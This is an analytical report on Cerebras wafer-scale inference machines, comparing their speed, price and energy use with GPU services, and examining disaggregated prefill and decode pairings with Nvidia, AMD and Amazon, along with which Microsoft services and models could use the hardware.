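The advantage varies from a little over twofold to more than fiftyfold, depending mostly on the competitor. The gaps are narrowest against services or machines that their operators tuned for speed. Cerebras published the Maverick result a week after Nvidia demonstrated about 1,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* showed Cerebras running 2.4 times as fast as its nearest rival. CoreWeave's 33 tokens per second in August is weak evidence of what GPUs can do, because CoreWeave was also the cheapest of the 20 services and presumably ran large batches.

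For Microsoft, the most relevant comparison is with its own Azure service. Cerebras was six times as fast on the same model in the August figures from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. A 500-token answer, including the time the model spent reasoning, took 1.8 seconds on Cerebras and 9.2 on Azure. Almost all of the difference came from decode. Cerebras returned its first token in 0.49 seconds and Azure in 1.01, but Google took only 0.39 and the inference company Baseten 0.26. The wafer therefore has no clear advantage in prefill, which is one reason to pair it with other chips.

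The Kimi figure needs more caution. Artificial Analysis measured it on a private endpoint that Cerebras provided for the test, and other users may not have been competing for the machine. Cerebras also used speculative decoding, in which a quicker method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so each pass through the weights can yield more than one token. GPU services also use this technique, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but the speedup depends on how predictable the text is.

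The main evidence for the largest models comes from OpenAI. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, would run on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. This figure is a vendor's maximum, not an independent measurement, but it is more informative than projections for machines that few customers have used. For example, Cerebras extrapolated from internal tests to claim that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models of more than 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI's figure also suggests that Xie and colleagues were optimistic in August when they credited the CS-3 with 2,000 tokens per second on frontier models.

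A whole task speeds up less than text generation does, because part of the time goes to prefill and running tools, which a faster decoder doesn't shorten. According to Cerebras, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than on the standard service, and answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, 6.9 times faster.

### Price and energy per token

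Cerebras charges more for its speed. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared the time and price of completing an average task from the firm's intelligence tests.

| Service | Minutes per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 |
| Groq | 3.5 | $0.32 |
| Azure | 3.8 | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 6.4 | $0.21 |
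| CoreWeave | 10.5 | $0.07 |

Cerebras was about four times as fast as Azure for a little over twice the price. Its answers may also have been slightly less accurate. On tests that check whether a service preserves the model's quality, it scored 92 percent of the reference result and Azure 97 percent.

Cerebras has claimed 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud on this model for less than twice the cost. But in the October figures, it was roughly eight times as fast as the median of twelve other services, for more than three times the price. That median was about 7 minutes and $0.23 per task, and it excludes Groq and SambaNova, which also sell access to their own hardware. These are retail prices, which include profit or loss, and Microsoft will have negotiated its own terms.

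There is less evidence on energy use. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measured Nvidia's H100 and H200 and found that larger batches can reduce the energy per token by spreading the fixed consumption over more tokens. The same should apply to a wafer, so its energy per token should depend heavily on how many people are using the machine.

*Token Arena* (2026) illustrates this by estimating the energy gpt-oss-120b uses per token on Cerebras. It assumes a 23-kilowatt wafer at 70 percent utilization, adds 20 percent for cooling and other overheads, and divides by an observed speed of 2,988 tokens per second with a 10,000-token prompt. This gives 6.5 joules per token if one user has the wafer to themselves, and about 0.18 joules after allowing for others sharing it. The calculation uses no metered electricity data and assumes a single wafer,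 although the model needs at least two because it takes up about 60 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight.

*WaferLLM* directly compares a wafer-scale chip with a GPU, but both are old hardware. Its software was up to 1.7 times as energy-efficient on a WSE-2 as standard software on Nvidia's A100, a much smaller advantage than its speedup of up to 38.6 times. Kozyrakis concluded that designs using HBM and similar memory have a fundamental advantage in output per watt and per dollar. Both findings can be true because the advantage shifts from the wafer to the GPU as batches grow.

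Cerebras claims that the CS-4 produces up to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the CS-3, based on internal tests and projections. Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement, because each wafer does twice the work for nearly twice the power. Cerebras' claim is for a "CS-4 solution", which may include other chips that handle prefill. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026) credits that arrangement with up to five times the throughput. For the CS-5, Cerebras is aiming for 3 million tokens per second per megawatt on the largest models, or a third of a joule per token.

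## Dividing the work between Cerebras machines and other chips

An operator can split a request between a Cerebras machine and other chips. In this arrangement, called disaggregated inference, GPUs or similar chips run prefill and the Cerebras machine runs only decode. Cerebras announced pairings of this kind with Amazon in March 2026, AMD in July and Nvidia in December. The Nvidia pairing matters most for Microsoft, which already owns many Nvidia racks.

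### One request on two machines

Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes the system that Cerebras put into production in November. A request passes through it in five steps:

1. The prompt reaches a scheduler, which chooses a prefill machine.
2. The prefill machine processes the prompt and builds the KV cache.
3. Cerebras software called KV Portal sends the cache over the network to the Cerebras machines. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write into another's memory without going through its operating system.
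4. The Cerebras machines decode the answer.
5. The answer streams back to the user, and the Cerebras machines can reuse the space for another request.

Each group of machines needs a full copy of the model, because prefill and decode both use all its layers. GPUs have plenty of HBM to hold the extra copy.

Separating the stages also stops them from interfering with each other. When they share machines, a batch of long new prompts can delay answers that other users are already reading, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) explains. But separating them means the operator has to keep two pools of machines in balance. The wafers sit idle if there are too few prefill machines, and finished caches wait in a queue if there are too few wafers.

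### Why each stage suits a different chip

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, is nearly the opposite of a CS-3. The memory and power figures below come from Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). The rack's computing power is 72 times the B300 figure implied by the previous section's comparison of 16 GPUs with one wafer.

| | GB300 NVL72 rack | One CS-3 |
|---|---|---|
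| Memory | 20 TB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Computing power | nearly 1,000 petaflops, at low precision | 15.6 petaflops |
| Power | 135 kW | up to 27 kW |

Per kilowatt, the GPU rack has about 12 times the computing power of the CS-3, while the CS-3 has about 180 times the memory bandwidth. The GPUs would lose most of their computing advantage if measured at the precision used for the CS-3's figure. Even so, prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decode needs mostly bandwidth, so it makes sense to run prefill on the GPUs and decode on the CS-3.

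Talpade says the wafer has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 GPU. That figure matches the CS-4, but the CS-3s in the November deployment have about 2,600 times the GPU's bandwidth.

Wafers can handle prefill quickly. The four that Llama 3.1 70B needs have 62 petaflops between them, enough in principle to process a very long prompt in under a second. But arithmetic on wafers is expensive, and their unusual memory bandwidth goes mostly unused while they process a prompt. Moving prefill to other chips therefore lets the same wafers produce more answers, though it does little to make any one answer arrive sooner than it would on Cerebras machines alone.

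### The size of the KV cache

The network has to carry the whole KV cache, whose size is:

cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each layer stores a key and a value for every token. Each is a list of numbers whose length is the number of KV heads times the head size. A head is one of several lookups a layer makes in parallel over the earlier tokens. To save space, many models let several heads share one set of keys and values.

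In Meta's published design, Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, the cached keys and values take up 327,680 bytes per token. A 100,000-token prompt, a typical length for coding tools, therefore needs a cache of about 33 gigabytes.

Newer models need much less memory for the cache. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b keeps a full cache in only half of its 36 layers and uses a smaller head size, so it needs about a ninth as much per token. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with about 3 trillion parameters. Only 24 of its 93 layers have a cache that grows with the prompt, while the other 69 keep a small state of fixed size. Chieng also assumes one byte per number instead of two, which halves the size of the cache.

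### When the transfer cancels the gain

Suppose a GPU service generates 100 tokens per second for one user and a Cerebras machine generates 1,000. These are round assumptions, not measurements of Llama. Each token then takes 9 milliseconds less on Cerebras. Moving the cache finishes the answer sooner than leaving the whole request on the GPUs only if the answer has more tokens than the transfer time divided by 9 milliseconds.

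| Total network speed | Time to send 33 GB | Break-even answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 GB/s (one 100-gigabit link) | 2.6 seconds | 291 tokens |
| 50 GB/s (one 400-gigabit link) | 0.66 seconds | 73 tokens |
| 150 GB/s (the most one CS-3 can receive) | 0.22 seconds | 24 tokens |
| 600 GB/s (the most four CS-3s can receive) | 0.05 seconds | 6 tokens |

The last row is possible because each wafer holds different layers and needs only their part of the cache.

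Even on the slowest of these networks, Cerebras finishes a 500-token answer in 3.1 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the GPUs. But an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, may read 100,000 tokens and reply with a 50-token command. On either of the two slower networks, that command would arrive later than if the GPUs had generated it themselves. The break-even point also depends on how fast the GPUs run. Against a GPU service tuned to run at 400 tokens per second, every figure in the last column is six times higher.

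An operator can avoid much of the delay by sending each layer's cache as soon as the GPUs finish that layer. Llama needs about 27 quadrillion operations to process a 100,000-token prompt, roughly half of them to compare tokens with one another. If a group of GPUs sustains 10 petaflops, prefill takes 2.7 seconds, and a network carrying 12 gigabytes per second can move nearly all of the cache during those 2.7 seconds.

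Overlapping the cache transfer with prefill works less well for the later steps of an agent's task. If the GPUs have kept the cache from the previous step, they only have to process the text added since then, which takes a fraction of a second. If the wafers have discarded their copy to make room for other users, the full 33 gigabytes must cross the network again, and prefill is too short to overlap with much of the transfer.

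The transfer can also leave the wafers idle. The four wafers running Llama have 36 gigabytes left after storing the model, enough for only one of these caches, so the next can't arrive until the current answer is finished. At 50 gigabytes per second, the wafers would wait 0.66 seconds for each cache, then generate a 500-token answer in half a second. A model with a smaller cache avoids this, because one user's cache can arrive while the wafers decode for others.

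GPU racks could store the caches of users who are between steps. A GB300 rack has room for about 600 of the 33-gigabyte caches. SemiAnalysis expects pairing the CS-4 with HBM-based machines to make up for much of its memory shortage. That seems right for idle caches, but a cache that the wafer is using still has to fit on the wafer.

Balancing the two pools is harder when answers vary in length. In the Llama example, prefill takes 2.7 seconds and a 500-token answer takes half a second to decode, so one set of wafers needs more than five groups of GPUs to keep it busy. With 5,000-token answers, one group of GPUs can supply almost two sets of wafers. An operator whose traffic shifts between these extremes will often have idle machines in one pool unless it can give them other work.

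According to a Cerebras engineering talk, summarized in QCon San Francisco's *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026), dividing the work can deliver up to five times the throughput but makes inference a distributed-systems problem. In March, Cerebras (2026) acknowledged that the divided arrangement is best for large, stable workloads. It wrote that most customers have a changing mix, for which the undivided arrangement is still ideal, and that it expected most of them to want both.

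### The Amazon, AMD and Nvidia pairings

| Announced in 2026 | Prefill hardware | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | AWS Trainium 3 | 5 times the high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint | not stated |
| 23 July | AMD Helios racks | up to 5 times the tokens per second per watt | Cerebras machines alone, in a model of the system |
| 17 November | AMD Instinct GPUs | 5 times the throughput per megawatt | CS-3s alone, measured on one service |
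| 1 December | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks | greater throughput per megawatt, with no figure | not stated |

The two AMD claims compare a pairing with Cerebras machines doing both stages, and the Amazon claim probably does too. None of these figures uses GPUs alone as the baseline, so a company that already runs GPUs can't conclude that adding Cerebras machines will give it five times as many tokens per megawatt. For work that can wait, it might get fewer tokens per megawatt than it does now.

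**Amazon.** AWS plans to run prefill on its own Trainium chips and send the cache to CS-3s over its Elastic Fabric Adapter network. The March announcements don't specify the Trainium generation, but Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026) identifies it as Trainium 3. Cerebras's March post doesn't define "hardware footprint". According to StorageNewsletter, the company promised AWS "the same 5x throughput benefits" as its AMD system in August. This wording suggests that both claims use the same baseline.

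Amazon (2026) also quotes an AWS vice president, David Brown, predicting inference "an order of magnitude faster" than anything then available. The comparison is presumably with GPU services, and most of the added speed would come from the CS-3 itself. Amazon promised in the release to launch on Amazon Bedrock within a couple of months, but by August Cerebras expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027.

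Amazon's exclusivity claim does not appear to shut Microsoft out. In its release, Amazon described Cerebras's disaggregated service as available exclusively through Bedrock, but Cerebras has since launched a disaggregated service in its own cloud and offered the software to other companies. Any exclusivity therefore either covers only the Trainium version or has ended.

AMD (2026) based the July figure on the two companies' modeling of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. They compared a Helios rack combined with Cerebras wafers against wafers alone, at a similar speed for each user.

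The best evidence that the approach works is a measurement Cerebras made in its own cloud. On 14 November it switched on disaggregation for a shared gpt-oss-120b service and recorded throughput per megawatt before and after. Talpade reports a fivefold increase with no loss of generation speed.

This doesn't confirm the July estimate for Kimi, a much larger model. The compact cache of gpt-oss-120b is easy to send over the network. The published chart covers a little over four hours on one service, and the mix of prompts may have changed during that time. The transfer delay would appear in the wait for the first token, which could have grown even though generation speed didn't change.

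If the figure counts the GPUs' electricity, as it should, each wafer's output must have risen more than fivefold, so prefill had been reducing it by more than four fifths. The gain is smaller for traffic with shorter prompts or longer answers. If prefill takes up a fifth of the wafers' time, for example, moving it to other chips can raise their output by at most a quarter.

On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear collaboration that starts by pairing GB300 NVL72 racks for prefill with CS-3s for decode. Nvidia's open-source Dynamo software schedules requests, sends them to machines that may already hold a useful cache, and moves caches between types of memory. KV Portal runs on the Nvidia GPUs and sends the cache to the CS-3s by RDMA over Ethernet.

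The two companies expect the service to reach Cerebras's own cloud by the end of 2026 and say deployments in customers' data centers have begun. For 2027, they plan versions with Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which would let Cerebras use Nvidia's fast interconnect. GeekRadar points out that the fivefold figure applies to the AMD system and that there is no equivalent figure for Nvidia's.

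### What the Nvidia pairing offers Microsoft

A cloud company with GB300 racks could add Cerebras machines for decode without replacing anything. Nvidia says operators can move its GPUs between prompt processing and other work as demand changes, which would reduce the balancing problem. If prompts were short one afternoon, Microsoft could use the spare GPUs for ordinary inference. Decoding on the wafers would also free GPU capacity, so the existing racks could handle more requests.

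Cerebras made this case before Microsoft signed. On its June earnings call, according to Converge Digest, it suggested that companies with large GPU fleets could become partners for decode. It also argued that hyperscalers are especially well placed to divide the work this way because they can route each kind of traffic to the machines that suit it. Microsoft fits both descriptions, but that doesn't show that the argument persuaded it. The Nvidia pairing became public only after the October signing, although Microsoft could have known about it earlier.

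The benefit depends on where the machines are. The reference design puts the GPUs and the Cerebras machines in one cluster because sending Llama's 33-gigabyte cache to another site at 10 gigabytes per second would take more than three seconds. If Microsoft is renting capacity at Cerebras's sites, which seems slightly more likely than not, Cerebras would have to supply the prefill machines there, and Microsoft's own racks would contribute little. If Microsoft is installing CS-3s in its own buildings, it could use the GPUs it already has. It would still need water cooling for the CS-3s and a fast Ethernet connection to the GPUs. Many Nvidia clusters use InfiniBand, a rival to Ethernet, and would need additional links.

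The companies are also aiming at a limited part of the market, which BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) describes as the premium end of inference, where customers pay extra for speed. Microsoft would have little reason to move decode off its GPUs for other workloads. Nvidia also sells its own low-latency hardware.

There is no public sign that Microsoft is using the Nvidia design. Neither company named a customer when they announced it, according to Voltgrid News. Microsoft is probably not among the customers whose deployments have begun, because Feldman expects no revenue from Microsoft before 2027, though preparatory work could have started sooner. A month after Microsoft signed, Talpade published a list of companies with early access to the divided system. It includes AWS, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute but not Microsoft, though Talpade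 doesn't say the list is complete. Talpade mentions Copilot, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, but only as an example of an application that needs fast inference.

Microsoft could also pair the wafers with its own Maia chips. Cerebras offers a version of its software that covers only decode and the cache transfer, so a partner can supply its own scheduler and prefill system. Amazon's use of Trainium shows that Cerebras will work with a cloud company's in-house chip. Microsoft's engineers would have to make Maia produce a cache in a form the wafers can use, which would be substantial but routine work. Talpade doesn't mention Maia, and this is conjecture based on what the software allows.

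## Which Microsoft services could use the faster machines

Neither company has named a Microsoft service that will run on Cerebras machines, so any list of candidates is conjecture. Some services fit the hardware much better than others, though, because fast decode is worth paying for only when a person or a later step in the work is waiting for the text.

### Who gains from faster text

People read about four words per second. A service that generates 80 tokens per second is more than ten times faster, so someone reading a short answer as it appears would barely notice a further speedup. The gain is much larger when the model writes text that nobody reads, such as the reasoning before an answer or the commands an agent gives to other software.

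Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 50 steps. At each step it calls the model, which writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and code. The agent then runs the code and gives the result to the model in the next call. Each call depends on the previous result, so the calls can't overlap and the user waits for all 50,000 tokens. The last two columns of the table add time for prefill and for running tests.

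| Tokens per second | Generation only | Whole task, with 5 seconds of other work per step | Whole task, with 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 min 25 s | 14 min 35 s | 27 min 5 s |
| 300 | 2 min 47 s | 6 min 57 s | 19 min 27 s |
| 1,000 | 50 s | 5 min | 17 min 30 s |

The lowest speed is realistic for a leading model in late 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the autumn, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 for a more expensive version.

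If the tests are slow, even a twelvefold increase in generation speed makes the whole task only about one and a half times faster. Going from 80 to 300 tokens per second achieves four fifths of the possible time saving, and GPUs can reach 300 on some large models. In this example, Cerebras therefore saves about two minutes compared with a well-tuned GPU service and almost ten minutes compared with an ordinary one.

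Generation takes up a larger share of the time in some other work. Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produces tokens up to 14 times faster and finishes professional tasks 5.6 times faster, which implies that generation took up almost 90 percent of the original time.

### Why overnight batches gain little

Suppose a company wants 1,000-token summaries of 10,000 documents by morning. The summaries don't depend on one another, so a GPU can work on many at once. SemiAnalysis measured roughly 4,900 output tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b on one B200. At that rate, the GPU would finish in about 35 minutes. Each summary would arrive at only 50 tokens per second, but nobody would be waiting for it. The company would care about the price, which is lower on GPUs.

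机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, repeats Cerebras's own timing of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes on Cerebras, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. That is an average of 16 seconds per question against 113, a real difference for someone asking one question. But the questions are independent, so anyone who needed all the answers could send them to an ordinary service at the same time and finish far sooner than either total.

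Faster generation can shorten a long chain of dependent steps, even one that runs overnight. An agent that makes 5,000 calls in sequence and writes 1,000 tokens per call spends about 17 hours generating text at 80 tokens per second, and 1.4 hours at 1,000. OpenAI says its researchers usually start experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that faster generation is beginning to allow several rounds in a working day. That will be true only of experiments that spend most of their time generating text.

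### What OpenAI has done with Cerebras machines

OpenAI's use of Cerebras is the closest precedent for Microsoft. In February 2026, OpenAI released its first product on the hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, as a research preview for its coding agent, Codex. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that the model generated more than 1,000 tokens per second and was OpenAI's first GPT model that didn't run on Nvidia hardware. The speed came partly from the model's size. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, Spark was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex for real-time coding, so programmers got faster replies from a less capable model.

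Ultrafast mode removed most of that compromise in August by speeding up GPT-5.6 Sol itself, from about 53 tokens per second to as many as 750, according to 机器之心. OpenAI suggested using the mode to diagnose outages, check transactions for fraud, answer shoppers' questions and handle customer support by voice. Customers can estimate what delay costs them in each of these uses.

There is little evidence of how many customers want this speed. OpenAI opened Ultrafast to a selected group and quoted one of them, the trading firm Jane Street, praising how fast it is. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* sign-up page says that capacity is limited and that the company will choose customers partly by how well their work suits the service. A waiting list could therefore result from strong demand or from small supply. In January, OpenAI argued that people use AI more, and for more valuable work,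 when it responds in real time, which is plausible, but it gave no usage figures. Its enlarged order from Cerebras is better evidence of demand, because OpenAI can see how its own customers behave.

OpenAI's next fast service weakens the case that Microsoft needs Cerebras. On 1 October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced that an Ultrafast mode for the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra was running on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, up to eight times faster than the standard mode. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast服务层级* (DoNews, 2026), a machine-written news item, gives a peak of 300 tokens per second. That is less than half the speed Cerebras reaches with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the models differ.

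OpenAI hasn't explained the choice. Cerebras was short of data center space that autumn, and Astra may also be a larger model that needs more wafers. Microsoft owns many Blackwell GPUs and could presumably offer a similar service on them. It would need Cerebras for higher speeds or extra capacity.

### The price of faster output

OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI had not announced a price for the Ultrafast version when Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (2026) described it two days after the launch. Prices for other fast services give some idea of what customers will pay.

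| Faster option | Speed compared with the slower service | Price compared with the slower service |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode in Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Fast mode in Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast | about 1.6 times | 2 times |
| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras instead of Azure | about 4 times | 2.2 times |

The Codex figures come from *Speed*, an OpenAI page for developers. Astra's speeds are the 84 and 54 tokens per second given above, which come from different testers. Its price rises from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $20 and $100. The Cerebras row uses Artificial Analysis's October figures for time and price per task.

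Cerebras's customers got a larger speedup than users of OpenAI's fast modes, for roughly the same markup. The comparison is rough because gpt-oss-120b is much smaller and suits the wafer well, and because OpenAI's fast modes also provide steadier service at busy times, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. Even so, it suggests that Microsoft could sell Cerebras's speed without charging more than developers already pay for a modest improvement.

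Advertised speedups also depend on how slow the standard service is. WorkOS, a software company, timed a coding agent on the same task four times in each of four setups. OpenAI's priority service, since renamed Fast mode, cut the median time from 1,544 seconds to 1,052 and raised the estimated cost from $10.73 to $20.36. Fast mode in Codex was about 1.4 times faster than ordinary Codex, but it still took 1,569 seconds and cost $29.84, which made it no faster than the cheapest setup, at $10.73.

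For the agent with 50 steps, faster service can be worth the extra cost if a programmer is waiting. The 50,000 output tokens cost $2.50 at Astra's standard price. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists stored context at $1 per million tokens, so rereading 100,000 tokens of it at each step would add $5. Going from 80 to 1,000 tokens per second saves almost ten minutes, or about $16 for a programmer who costs $100 an hour. The faster service could charge up to about three times the standard price and still be worth using. But many programmers start an agent and turn to something else, and the time saved may be worth almost nothing to them.

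### Which models Microsoft could run

Putting a new model on a wafer takes more work than putting it on a GPU. Engineers have to divide its layers among wafers, spread each calculation over thousands of cores and check that the answers are still accurate. GPU software already handles most new designs, because nearly every developer tests on Nvidia hardware. Microsoft could therefore offer a model sooner if it already ran on Cerebras machines.

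OpenAI's models have the longest head start on Cerebras hardware. Feldman said in January that OpenAI and Cerebras had spent a couple of months making the gpt-oss models run well on Cerebras processors, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That work helps explain why Codex-Spark appeared so soon after OpenAI signed its contract. Microsoft might have to wait longer for a model that Cerebras's engineers haven't worked on.

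Microsoft appears to have the rights it needs to run OpenAI's models on Cerebras systems. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, it can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and its rights include the weights and the code for running them. The companies amended the agreement in April 2026 to make Microsoft's license non-exclusive. Neither announcement limited the kind of hardware Microsoft may use, though the full contract could. Microsoft's rights may also cover OpenAI's share of the work to adapt GPT-5.6 Sol to the wafer. Microsoft needs no special permission to run gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI has released the weights under an open license.

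Microsoft is no longer the exclusive cloud seller of OpenAI's models, which gives it a reason to care about speed. CloudPrice lists GPT-6 Astra on both Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and Bedrock is due to get Cerebras machines in early 2027. If Amazon runs OpenAI's models on those machines, Azure could be selling the same models at a fraction of the speed. Amazon hasn't said it will, so this is only a possible motive.

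### The candidates

**Microsoft Foundry** seems the most likely place to start. Businesses use this part of Azure to access models from OpenAI and many other developers. Microsoft could add a fast version of one model at a higher price and leave everything else unchanged, so only customers who wanted the speed would pay for it. Amazon plans to sell the faster service the same way.

Azure has clear room to get faster, since it ran gpt-oss-120b at about a sixth of Cerebras's speed in August. It also doesn't seem to have offered Ultrafast for Astra. Opper, which resells access to models through several suppliers, lists only one supplier of Astra with an ultrafast option, presumably OpenAI.

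An open model such as gpt-oss-120b would be the easiest to launch, while GPT-5.6 Sol would attract more customers. But Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and by the time the service opens, many customers may want a successor, which engineers would first have to adapt to the Cerebras systems.

**GitHub Copilot**, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, needs speed most. Its agent works much like the one in the example, and some of its competitors already use Cerebras. OpenAI uses it for Codex, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, signed a capacity agreement with Cerebras in 2026. GitHub has also sold speed before, through a faster mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it began previewing in Copilot in February 2026.

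Copilot's code completion, which suggests the next few words as a programmer types, would gain much less than its agent. A 20-token suggestion takes a quarter of a second at 80 tokens per second, and small models on GPUs are already faster than that. The main difficulty with running the agent on wafers is its long prompts, which fill the wafer's memory quickly and would raise the price. Copilot users can also choose models from several developers, and nothing public suggests that anyone has adapted Anthropic's to run on wafers. A fast mode would therefore probably cover only one or two of the available models.

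**Voice products** need quick replies, but fast decode helps only some of them. Speech comes out at two or three words per second, so any modern accelerator can keep up once speech begins. Callers are annoyed by the silence beforehand. If the model generates 500 tokens of reasoning before it speaks, the caller waits more than six seconds at 80 tokens per second and half a second at 1,000. With faster decode, a voice agent that has to look up an order and work out a refund could generate more reasoning without an awkward pause. An agent that only gives opening hours would hardly improve, because most of its delay comes from the network, prefill and converting speech to text. Microsoft sells voice tools to call centers, so it has customers for both kinds of agent.

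Security software has a similar need. According to Cerebras, the security company CrowdStrike uses Cerebras machines to check business traffic in transit with language models. Microsoft sells products that compete with CrowdStrike's, but there is no sign that it plans to do the same.

**Microsoft 365 Copilot**, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs, is a weaker candidate despite its many users. Much of its work is summarizing messages and drafting short passages, and a 300-token summary takes less than four seconds at 80 tokens per second. Customers generally pay a fixed monthly fee per user, so Microsoft would have to absorb the cost of faster machines. Copilot's research agents, which read many documents and reason at length, would benefit more. Microsoft could send only those requests to Cerebras, though the long documents would again take up a lot of memory.

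**Microsoft's own MAI models** raise no licensing questions, and Microsoft could design future ones to suit the wafer. gentic.news' *Cerebras Systems vs Microsoft* lists MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026 that uses 35 billion parameters per token. Kimi K2.6, which Cerebras has run at 981 tokens per second, uses 32 billion, so a similar speed seems possible. The number of wafers needed would depend on the model's total size.

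A reasoning model would benefit from the speed, but Cerebras has not announced support for any MAI model, and Microsoft has its own Maia chips to run them. MAI models would make more sense as a later addition than as the reason for the contract.

### Training

Nothing public suggests that Microsoft wants the machines for training. Cerebras presents its cloud business as a fast inference service, and its agreements with OpenAI and Amazon are also for inference.

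The machines can train models. Cerebras keeps the parameters in external memory and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. This would be far too slow for decode, but training applies each parameter to a large batch of text, so the slow link matters less. The arrangement also makes programming easier. In an example from Sacra, training a 175-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 lines of code on 4,000 GPUs and 565 on Cerebras machines.

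That is attractive to a laboratory without a large engineering team, but Microsoft already has the engineers, the GPU clusters and the software. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic, and GPUs do much more arithmetic per dollar.

Reinforcement learning may be an exception. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so much of the work is ordinary text generation. The longest attempts can hold up the whole batch, and faster decoding would shorten that wait. Microsoft could generate the attempts on Cerebras machines and update the model on GPUs, but it would have to copy the new parameters to the wafers over the same slow links after each round of updates.

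## Microsoft's Nvidia purchases and its shortage of capacity

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Microsoft might have signed with Cerebras simply to get more machines, but it buys and rents so much computing that Cerebras can add very little to the total. The revenue Cerebras expects from all its customers in 2027 equals about six days of Microsoft's capital spending.

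### Spending and capacity in late 2026

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter ended 30 September 2026, the last quarter before it signed with Cerebras. That was 30 percent more than a year earlier but below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Hood said the figure reflected other companies' delays in delivering capacity. She expected more than $50 billion in the December quarter and about $170 billion for calendar 2026, down from the July forecast of about $175 billion (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*).

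The table shows that spending has shifted toward short-lived assets, mainly processors. The 2025 figures come from Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm, and the June figures from the July earnings call published by Microsoft (2026). The September 2026 share and the number of new data centers come from *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese news report by 陆 (2026). The amounts in the last two columns are estimates calculated from rounded shares.

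| Quarter ended | Capital spending | Short-lived share | Data centers added | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | – | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | about two thirds | 31 | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three quarters | 24 | $34 billion | $11 billion |

Spending on short-lived assets has therefore roughly doubled in a year. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) interprets the shift as a sign that Microsoft is prioritizing equipment that brings in revenue quickly. That probably explains part of the increase, but higher memory and storage prices also raised the total.

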